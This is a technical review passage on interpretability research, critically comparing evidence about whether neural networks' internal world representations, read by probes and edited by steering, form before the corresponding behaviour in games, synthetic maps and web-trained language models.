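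Both curves also have to come from the same inputs, and the probe has to be too weak to solve the task itself. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes one way to check the probe's strength. It probes a robot-control network for how much of a task remains, using probes of increasing size and training each size once on the true labels and once on shuffled ones. A large probe can memorise shuffled labels but can't find a pattern in them, so its gain on the true labels counts only if it is clearly bigger than its gain on the shuffled ones. This check doesn't catch a probe that learns a real rule from a re-encoded copy of the input. To catch that, researchers still need a baseline, such as a probe trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights.

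### Answers that a probe finds first

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million weights on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting and arithmetic. Each task had three levels of difficulty. Billa counted a task as acquired once the network answered at least half the questions correctly at three checkpoints in a row. At each checkpoint of the five smallest networks, Billa also trained a linear probe for each task to predict the next character of the correct answer from the final layer's activations.

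These are results for the middle level of difficulty. The last two columns describe the smallest network at its last checkpoint before acquisition.

| Task | Acquired at step (405,000 weights) | Acquired at step (151 million) | Whole answers correct (%) | Characters the probe got right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy five digits | 700 | 400 | 0 | 81 |
| Compare two numbers | 400 | 100 | 49 | 94 |
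| Odd or even number of ones | 900 | 900 | 49 | 87 |
| Add two-digit numbers | 5,700 | 2,600 | 43 | 75 |
| Remainder after division | 6,500 | 3,500 | 46 | 79 |
| Multiply one digit by two | 6,900 | 3,400 | 44 | 76 |

The probe is ahead in every row, but it is scored on each character, while the network is scored on whole answers. A probe that gets 75% of characters right, with independent errors, would get 56% of two-digit sums and 42% of three-digit sums entirely right. The network's 43% is between those figures, so it is hardly behind the probe.

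In the comparison task, the answer is the word LESS, EQUAL or GREATER, spelled letter by letter. A probe that guessed between L and G, then used the correct earlier letters to spell the rest without error, would get one letter in 11 wrong on average, a score of 91%. The same strategy would score 86% on ODD and EVEN. The probe's actual scores of 94% and 87% are therefore weak evidence that the network had begun to compare numbers or count ones. Billa notes that some of these probes score highly even on random weights.

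The number of characters in an answer explains less of the probe's lead on copying and remainders. A probe with 81% of characters right would get about 35% of five-digit copies right, but the network got none. Most remainders in this task have one digit, so the number of characters explains little of the difference between 79% and 46%. The probe seems to extract information that the output doesn't yet use. However, the network's output is also essentially a weighted sum of these final activations, and it uses the same weights for all eight tasks, while each probe has its own weights for a single task. The probe's lead may only mean that the network's last step needs more tuning.

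These probes also detect the answer to a question rather than a world state. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes an "answer probe", which tests whether the network has finished its reasoning, from a "fact probe", which tests whether it has retrieved the facts it needs. An answer probe that succeeds early in arithmetic does not show whether a network represents an Othello board before it can find a legal move.

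### The gap for hard tasks

Billa's main claim is about the shape of the activations, which on every task collapse onto a few directions within roughly the first 1,000 steps and then spread out again. Billa measured this with RankMe, an effective number of directions much like the one in the three-phase study of OLMo and Pythia. On the hard tasks (addition, remainders and multiplication), RankMe reached its lowest value before the network learned the task. This held for every network at the middle level of difficulty, and also when Billa repeated the training with other random seeds. On easy tasks, the gap between the low point and learning disappears in the larger networks because they learn the task during the collapse.

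This result follows almost automatically from the timing. The collapse happens at about the same time for all tasks, and at this level no network learned a hard task before step 2,600. Anything that reliably happens in the first 1,000 steps would therefore come before the hard tasks are learned. RankMe also did not predict which hard task a network would learn first.

The order depends on the threshold, as in the invented example. Billa also tried defining acquisition by the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. With the threshold set a quarter of the way from the initial to the final value of this logarithm, the collapse came first in none of the hard cases. With the threshold set halfway, it came first in all cases for the smallest network but in only 22% for the one with 85 million weights. With the 50% accuracy threshold, it came first in 89% to 100%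 of cases. Billa prefers accuracy because the networks could answer hardly any questions at the looser thresholds. That is a reasonable basis for deciding when a network can do a task, but not for deciding whether the internal change came before any improvement in the output.

Billa also looked for a gap in Pythia-2.8B but found none on the seven standard tests. After screening seven more, Billa chose a logical deduction task, in which the model must work out the order of several things from clues. The model scored 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training, step 143,000. RankMe had collapsed by step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, and Billa reports a gap of about 49,000 steps.

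That figure matches the distance from step 1,000 to step 50,000, when the model still got three-quarters of the questions wrong. The threshold for the small networks was 50% accuracy, which would make the gap 142,000 steps. The gap is also between a change in geometry and behaviour, measured without a probe, on one task selected because the model learned it late. Billa does not give the size of the test set, but it was probably small, since the sets for the standard tests had between 16 and 200 items.

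### Skills that a prompt cannot yet elicit

An intervention can give better evidence than a probe, because the network itself has to produce the result. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) used interventions on diffusion models, which generate images by turning random noise into a picture step by step. These are not sequence models, but the question about order is the same.

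Each picture measured 32×32 pixels and showed a single circle. The prompt was a list of numbers that gave the circle's colour and size. The models trained on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each, and never on small blue ones. The test was whether they could draw a small blue circle by combining what they had learned about colour and size.

To follow the models' progress, Park and colleagues placed each checkpoint in a "concept space". In this experiment, it is a graph with one axis for how often the generated circle has the right colour and another for how often it has the right size, as judged by a separate classifier. A model that draws perfect small blue circles is in the top right corner. The path to that corner depends on how strongly each property changes the picture, a quantity they define as

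σᵢ = |∂G(z) / ∂zᵢ|

where z lists the properties and G turns them into a picture. If large and small circles differ greatly while red and blue are both close to purple, size has the stronger signal. Asked for a small blue circle, the model first draws small red ones, like those in its training data. Then the path turns sharply towards the correct colour.

At checkpoints around this turn, Park and colleagues tried to get small blue circles with the ordinary prompt, by adding or subtracting the component for a property such as "blue" inside the network, and by "overprompting". Overprompting means prompting for a stronger colour than usual, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). With the ordinary prompt, some of the five training runs reached nearly 100% after about 8,000 updates and others never succeeded. The other two methods worked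 in all five runs from about 6,000 updates.

A further test suggests that between 6,000 and 8,000 updates, the rest of the network could already draw small blue circles, but the model had not yet learned to connect the prompt to that ability. In runs where the ordinary prompt eventually worked, the researchers took the part of the finished network that converts the prompt into internal numbers and put it into earlier checkpoints. With this change, the model could draw small blue circles from about the same point in training as with the other two methods.

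The delay can be very long. In a similar experiment, models were trained on photographs of celebrities that included no women with hats. Interventions could make the models produce pictures of women with hats from about 500,000 updates, but ordinary prompts still had not done so after 2 million.

Two findings make it less likely that the stronger methods work earlier only because they give the model a stronger signal. If the model's response to "blue" grew gradually, an exaggerated prompt would pass the classifier's threshold before an ordinary one, and the gap between the two dates would reflect the amount of exaggeration. But the transplant leaves the prompt at its ordinary strength, and different methods began to work at about the same time, with none working much earlier. Still, the experiment compares two ways of eliciting a behaviour and doesn't measure when a world representation formed.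 Park and colleagues also point out that most of their evidence comes from simple synthetic pictures.

### Plans in a puzzle game

Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) tracked a representation and a behaviour through the training of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid, and a wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent is a recurrent network that learned from rewards over 250 million moves, not by predicting sequences.

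Bush and colleagues probed the agent's activations for plans. Finding the board there would prove little, because the agent sees the whole board at every move. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the probe finds. They averaged F1 over the labels so that "never", by far the most common label, did not dominate the score.

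A linear probe given only the 32 last-layer activations for a square scored about 0.85 for the agent's steps and 0.87 for the boxes. The same probe on the square's raw contents scored 0.23 and 0.25. This baseline is weak, since one square's contents carry no information about its surroundings. The gap for the agent's steps was still large with the eight neighbouring squares included, at 0.90 from the activations and 0.46 from the raw board.

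The finished agent uses these plans. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route and added the probes' directions to the last layer to steer the agent onto the long one. The agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% when they added random directions of the same size. Steering a box onto a longer route worked in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% with random directions.

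To see when the plans developed, they saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each. They measured behaviour by making the agent stand still for five steps before acting and counting how many more of 1,000 levels it solved with this extra time. The plans became readable mostly early in this period and improved slightly over the rest of training. The benefit from extra time grew over the same period, and so did the agent's ability to improve its plan while it waited.

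The study could hardly have found that the representation came first, because the labels for the probes come from what the agent does later. Early in training, an agent may move almost at random, so no probe can predict its route, even if the agent understands the board well. As its play becomes more purposeful, its route becomes easier to predict. The probe score therefore depends partly on the behaviour that the representation is supposed to precede. A probe for a fact about the level, such as whether a box can still reach a target, would avoid this problem.

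### Which reading fits?

The hidden-capability experiments best support the view that the internal ability comes first. The hidden progress during grokking and loss plateaus also supports this view. The robot and Sokoban studies fit the view that representation and behaviour grow together, but their checkpoints could miss a short delay between the two. Billa's results fit a third explanation at least as well as the first, which is that weak information is easier to detect with a probe than in the network's output.

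Behaviour can also improve while a probe's score stays flat. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a language model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% during reinforcement learning. Over 13 checkpoints, a probe for errors in which a number was off by three scored between 0.798 and 0.840 with no trend, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain in accuracy was small, however, so a matching change in the representation might have been too small to detect.

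Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, came closest to testing the three explanations against each other. The study covers six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight checkpoints each, on four kinds of short question. At every checkpoint, Xun measured how well a linear probe could read the target answer, how well the model's own output indicated it, and whether adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the output. The output score was

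s = z(correct answer) − max z(any other token)

where z is the number that the model gives a token before turning it into a probability.

On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the probes scored at least 0.99 at every checkpoint from step 1,000 on. The largest model's output scored 0.52 at step 1,000, 0.66 at step 16,000 and 0.91 at the end. The edits had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Xun concludes that models represent an answer long before they use it.

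The first checkpoint is too late to show that the representation came before the behaviour. The probes were already nearly perfect at step 1,000, and Xun has no result from random weights to compare them with, so the wording of the question may have been enough to predict the answer. The edits are also weak evidence that the models ignored the information. Xun edited one layer at a time, whereas the edits to Othello-GPT's board had to cover several layers. Five of the 48 tests showed a clear effect, and four of those pushed the output away from the right answer, but chance alone would produce about two clear effects.

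Othello would allow a better test. Using the same unfamiliar positions from the first update onwards, researchers would fit a new linear probe for the board at each checkpoint and compare it with Garg's baseline. They would also fit a linear readout for the legal moves to the final activations, using the same number of training examples. This readout would show how well the legal moves can be predicted from those activations, even if the network's own output weights are still poorly tuned. Finally, they would measure the total probability the network gives to illegal moves, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

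If the board representation comes first, the board probe should rise above its baseline while the fitted readout for legal moves is still poor. If the probe is just more sensitive than the output, the fitted readout should improve as early as the board probe, and only the network's own predictions should lag. If the representation and the behaviour develop together, all three curves should rise at the same time, whichever threshold the researchers choose.

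Researchers could then edit the board representation at each checkpoint to find out when the network starts to use it. This matters because a chess network's board can be almost perfectly readable in the last layer and still have little effect on its moves. Researchers could also put the finished network's later layers into an earlier checkpoint, as in the image experiments. If the moves immediately became legal, the early layers must already have represented the board in a usable form. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the early layers might have represented the board along different directions from those in the finished network.

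Training a new network would also avoid the risk of faulty public checkpoints. Xun found faulty files in the standard release of Pythia-2.8B, and according to a community report, its checkpoints from step 0 to step 6,300 were identical. A study that used them would have found no change in the representation or the behaviour over those steps. Billa used a different release of the model.

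## Do findings from synthetic games hold for web-trained language models?

A researcher who trains an Othello network can choose its training games, its size and when to save checkpoints. Few researchers have that control over a language model, so it would help if findings from games applied there too. Whether they do depends on which features of the games produced them. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) points out that even in games and navigation tasks, it is hard to tell which statistics of the data shape the representation.

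### What could block the inference

An Othello network learns one closed world, with 64 squares and one set of rules. Web text describes countries, novels, games and software, and often doesn't state which world a sentence belongs to. The finding that a network with a few million weights can represent its whole world may therefore not hold for web-trained models. Chawla and colleagues found that learning a second set of rules barely reduced a network's performance, but nobody knows how much performance would fall with thousands of worlds.

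Random games cover all the rules of Othello, but web text covers some facts far better than others. Researchers cannot fill these gaps with random data, because a randomly generated sentence about a village is usually false, whereas a randomly chosen legal move still follows the rules. The finding that random data work well may therefore not hold for web-trained models, and a representation may not form at a single point in their training.

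Text also contains mistakes. Suppose one in ten texts that name Australia's capital give it as Sydney. A network that predicts such text perfectly gives "Sydney" a probability of 10%, and training on more text of the same kind will not lower it. More Othello games always push a network towards the rules, so the finding that more data make the representation more accurate may not hold for web text. The network could still represent the true capital, along with the kinds of text that contain the mistake, much as Karvonen's chess networks represented both the board and the players' skill.

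The moves of an Othello game determine the board, so a probe's labels are always right. For text, researchers have to choose the labels, even when two states claim the same town or historians disagree about a date. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) describes facts that conflict with OLMo-2's training text because they have changed over time or experts hold rival views. In any probe study of a web-trained model, a low score can therefore mean that the model learned from sources that disagree with the researcher's labels.

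Poker lies somewhere between the two settings, because the hidden cards are definite but the record of play may not reveal them. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) found no large, complete collection of poker hands, so it trained a network on generated ones.

Small networks often train on the same data many times, whereas OLMo-2-7B trained only once on its main collection of about 4 trillion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). Findings about networks that memorise first and generalise later, as in grokking, may therefore not hold for web-trained models. This difference matters less for the chess results of Balogh and Jelasity, who made only three passes through their data.

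### A map learned from sentences

In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a web-trained language model with half a billion weights, on descriptions of an invented map. The map had 1,024 places scattered over 100 by 100 km, all with exactly known locations. The training sentences gave the distance and compass bearing from one place to another. They contained no coordinates, and each place name was a new token, so its spelling gave no hint of its location.

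After training on 80% of the pairs of places, the model predicted the distances between new pairs with an average error of 0.11%. With 40% of the pairs, the error was 2.63%. If the full data included every pair, even the smaller set related each place to about 400 others, far more than are needed to work out two coordinates. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can build a map from local descriptions, but not whether it can do so when those descriptions are sparse.

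Xia and colleagues probed the last layer with linear regressions and with small networks that had two hidden layers. These are the average errors on places left out of the probes' training:

| What the probe predicted | Nonlinear probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a place, from its name | 1.2 km | 5.0 km |
| Current position during a trip | 3.0 km | 18.7 km |
| Distance between two places | 0.85 km | 17.9 km |
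| Bearing from one place to another | 3.5° | 51.9° |

Before the extra training, the nonlinear probe's error was 39 km, about the same as always predicting the centre of the map. The linear probe's error of 5.0 km corresponds to an R² of 0.97 for one coordinate and 0.99 for the other, so a linear probe can recover most of the map.

The linear probe's failure on distances is no evidence against this. The distance between two places is

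√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

and no weighted sum of the four coordinates can compute it. A linear probe would fail even if the activations held both positions perfectly. The gap for trips is more informative, but the two probes may not have read the same network. Xia and colleagues say they compared them on a model trained only on routes, while the 3.0 km figure matches their result for a model that had learned the distances first.

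Xia and colleagues also trained a version on questions and answers, counting only its errors on the answers. It predicted new distances even better, with an average error of 0.003%, but the nonlinear probe's location estimates were now off by 23 km. The researchers explain that this version never had to predict the place names, so training did not directly organise their vectors. The probe also read only the last layer, and an earlier one may have held a better map. Accurate answers therefore do not guarantee that a probe can recover an accurate map from the layer it reads.

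### A wrong turn

Xia and colleagues next trained the model on shortest routes between places, written as directions such as "go east on r₃ for 3 km". They held out all routes between 200 of the places but kept routes from these places to others in the training data. The model found the exact shortest route for 83.6% of the held-out pairs.

To test how robust this was, they took 10,000 trips that the model had planned correctly, changed the step on the fastest road and let the model continue:

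| Change | Next road correct (%) | Later roads correct (%) | Distance from destination at the end (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Another road | 11.9 | 62.7 | 27.0 |
| Another distance | 58.8 | 77.7 | 20.2 |
| Opposite direction | 43.6 | 74.9 | 56.1 |

These failures are compatible with the probe's R² of 0.99 for the current position. The probe's average error is 3 km, and the roads are only 1 km apart. On a map 100 km wide, an error of that size still allows a very high R², but it is too large to identify which roads meet at the current position. The probe test also used ordinary trips, so it doesn't show whether the model still represented its position correctly after a change.

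The model recovered better when the change moved it to a point where many training routes had turned. Similarly, the Manhattan taxi networks handled detours badly after training on shortest paths. Xia and colleagues did not train a version on random walks, which would show whether wider coverage solves the problem here too.

The larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, found 89.9% of the shortest routes, but the probe's error for places was 2.7 km, more than twice that for the smaller model. Xia and colleagues also report that the extra training destroyed the models' general language abilities. By the end, the models had much in common with a network trained only on a synthetic world, so the experiment cannot show what happens to a map in a model that must also retain what it learned from the web.

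### How much data does a text environment need?

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate text environments. A software agent types an action, such as opening a cabinet, and the model predicts the environment's response. Three environments are structured: a household (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (SciWorld) and a text adventure (TextWorld). The other two, an online shop (WebShop) and a collection of software tools (StableToolBench), are open-ended.

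They varied the training data from 1,000 to 160,000 trajectories, or records of interaction, and used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The last column gives the share of replies that the 7-billion-parameter model predicted word for word after training on the standard amount of data:

| Environment | More data stopped helping at about | Exact replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Household | 20,000 trajectories | 99.9 |
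| Laboratory | 20,000 | 98.6 |
| Text adventure | 20,000 | 70.6 |
| Online shop | 70,000 | 79.1 |
| Software tools | Still helping at 160,000 | 48.9 |

The same pattern held for model size. A model with 1.5 billion weights did nearly as well as the largest one in the structured environments, but in the open-ended environments performance kept improving with more weights.

Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the complexity of the environments, but the models also received different information. For the household and the laboratory, the prompt described the full starting state, including what was inside closed cabinets. In the shop, the model had to invent search results for products it had never seen. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the success rate of one agent's simulated shopping trips rose from 56% of its real success rate to nearly 100%. Much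 of the difficulty therefore came from missing facts, which more training on how the shop works cannot supply.

Runs on less data also train for fewer updates. With the standard settings of five passes and 128 examples per update, 1,000 trajectories give about 39 updates and 160,000 give 6,250. The smallest runs may simply have stopped too soon.

One comparison kept the amount fixed while changing the coverage. Li, Wang and colleagues trained one laboratory simulator on 4,000 trajectories from a single agent, GPT-4o, and another on 1,000 from each of four agents. Other agents then played inside each simulator, and the researchers replayed their actions in the real environment. They computed

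consistency = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate when playing in the real environment

For agents that had supplied no training data, the average rose from 0.83 to 0.91 with the mixed data. The Othello studies lack an equal-sized comparison like this one, but the evidence is weak because most of the gain came from GPT-4o-mini. Its replayed success rate rose from 6.2% to 10.3%, or from about 12 games to 20 if each test used 200. Averaged over all four unseen agents, the replayed success rate hardly changed, at 33.3% and 33.7%.

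The experiments measure only predictions and do not probe the activations. The models also learned to predict the environment's replies, which is much more direct training in describing the state than a network gets from lists of moves alone.

### Editing "above" and "behind"

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B without further training on a small world. They gave it sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly in every layer they tested. This is weak evidence of a spatial representation, because the sentence contains the word "above" and a probe only has to detect it.

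If the model represents space, its directions for pairs such as "left" and "right" should be opposite. On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite, "left" and "right" scored 0.96 in the deepest layer tested, "above" and "below" scored 0.45, and "in front" and "behind" scored only 0.11. All three pairs scored above 0.97 after Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations to their main directions of variation. But this step discards much of what does not fit the pattern, and they report no comparison with unrelated words treated the same way.

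They then added each relation's direction to the activations just before the model answered a question about where an object was. In 100 attempts for each relation, the model gave the intended answer every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 for "in front of" and 5 for "behind". Overall, 74.3% of the edits worked. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is several tokens long, but this does not explain why "behind", a single word, did worst.

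In Othello, editing one disc changes which other squares are legal moves. Here the edit for "left" only has to make the model output "left", so it may promote the word without changing the object's represented position. A stronger test would edit the model's representation to put the cup to the left of the table, then ask where the table is relative to the cup. The correct answer would be "right", a word the edit itself should not promote.

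### The findings one by one

The table compares the main findings from games and other small worlds with the evidence from web-trained models. "Matched" means the evidence from web-trained models supports the same conclusion, even if it is only correlational.

| Finding in small worlds | In web-trained models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wider coverage gives a more reliable representation | Untested | No one has varied coverage at a fixed amount of text and probed the result |
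| More data give a more accurate representation | Matched | Facts that appear more often have more linear representations |
| Larger networks represent the world more accurately | Matched | Probes for places and dates improve with size in Llama-2 |
| About 25 million weights are enough | Contradicted | Much larger models fail to show a readable record of six simple facts |
| The representation forms early in training | Matched for common facts, contradicted for rare ones | The date depends on exposure |
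| The representation comes before the behaviour | Untested | No study has made a fair comparison for a world state |

The results on wrong turns and laboratory simulators fit the coverage argument, but they don't justify a stronger conclusion about coverage. Both come from models that received extra training on a small world, and neither shows that coverage changed a representation.

The main evidence that the amount of data matters is the link Merullo and colleagues found between co-occurrence and linearity. In a controlled experiment by Xia and colleagues, the probe's error for places rose from 1.2 to 2.1 km when the share of pairs in training fell from 80% to 40%. Their text contained no mistakes, so the experiment cannot show whether more data still helps when some of the text is false.

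The evidence on the smallest sufficient size comes from Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Their prompts list six pairs of words, such as "lock: balance", followed by some distracting text and a question about one of the pairs. They trained probes on a middle layer of Pythia models to read the right answer. Probe accuracy was at or barely above chance (one in six) in the models with 160 and 410 million weights, and 65% to 71% in those with 1 billion or more, with little further gain from size. Another layer of the smaller models might have done better, but the 410-million-weight model, 16 times the size of Othello-GPT, still failed a test that seems far easier than following a board. The number of weights a model needs to represent one closed world is therefore a poor guide to how many a web-trained model needs.

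Larger chess networks gain most on unfamiliar boards, whereas size hardly helped Llama-2 with US states that the probe had not seen. These results do not conflict, because Gurnee and Tegmark left the states out of the probe's training, not the model's.

Some representations in web-trained models also form early in training, including those of common relations and the order of mention that Zhou studied. But in Pythia-1.4B, the probe for word pairs improved at every checkpoint Ravulapalli and Chadha tested, up to the end of training.

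*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes retraining OLMo-2 1B from random weights. From step 200, when asked questions such as which of two countries is larger, the model gave answers that mostly followed how common the names were. An early rise in accuracy on such questions is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the countries' sizes.

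The word-pair study comes closest to testing whether a representation develops before the model's answers reflect it. At step 1,000, Pythia-1.4B answered 330 of 400 questions wrongly, and the probe found the right word in 23% of those cases. By the end of training, the model still answered 272 wrongly, but the probe found the right word in 83% of them.

This does not establish that the activations held information missing from the output, because the model's top answer can be wrong while its scores for the other words still indicate the right one. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore trained one classifier on the final activations and another on the model's scores for all the candidate words, and tested both on questions with new wording. On questions the finished model got wrong, the activation classifier was right 14.0% of the time and the score classifier 18.1%, and a finer measure showed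 no clear difference between them. Guessing among the six words would score 16.7%, so neither classifier worked well enough to draw much of a conclusion from the test.

*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) gives another reason to look beyond the top answer. In OLMo-7B, the right person's name was among the ten most likely answers to a factual question fairly early in training, well before the model ranked it first. A probe that found the name at that stage would find it before it became the model's top answer, but not necessarily before it showed up in the model's output probabilities.

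Interventions raise the opposite possibility, that a model holds information it cannot yet use. According to *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), Lepori and colleagues argued that language models may be unable to use some of the representations they build from a prompt. In Pythia-1.4B, adding the direction for the correct word fixed 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000 and 239 of 298 at step 8,000, while random directions fixed 5 and 12. So by step 8,000, about 6% of the way through training, the later layers could respond to the correct direction, although the model's own answers were still mostly wrong. But as with "left" and "right", the edit may have made the answer word itself more likely instead of correcting the model's record of the pairs.
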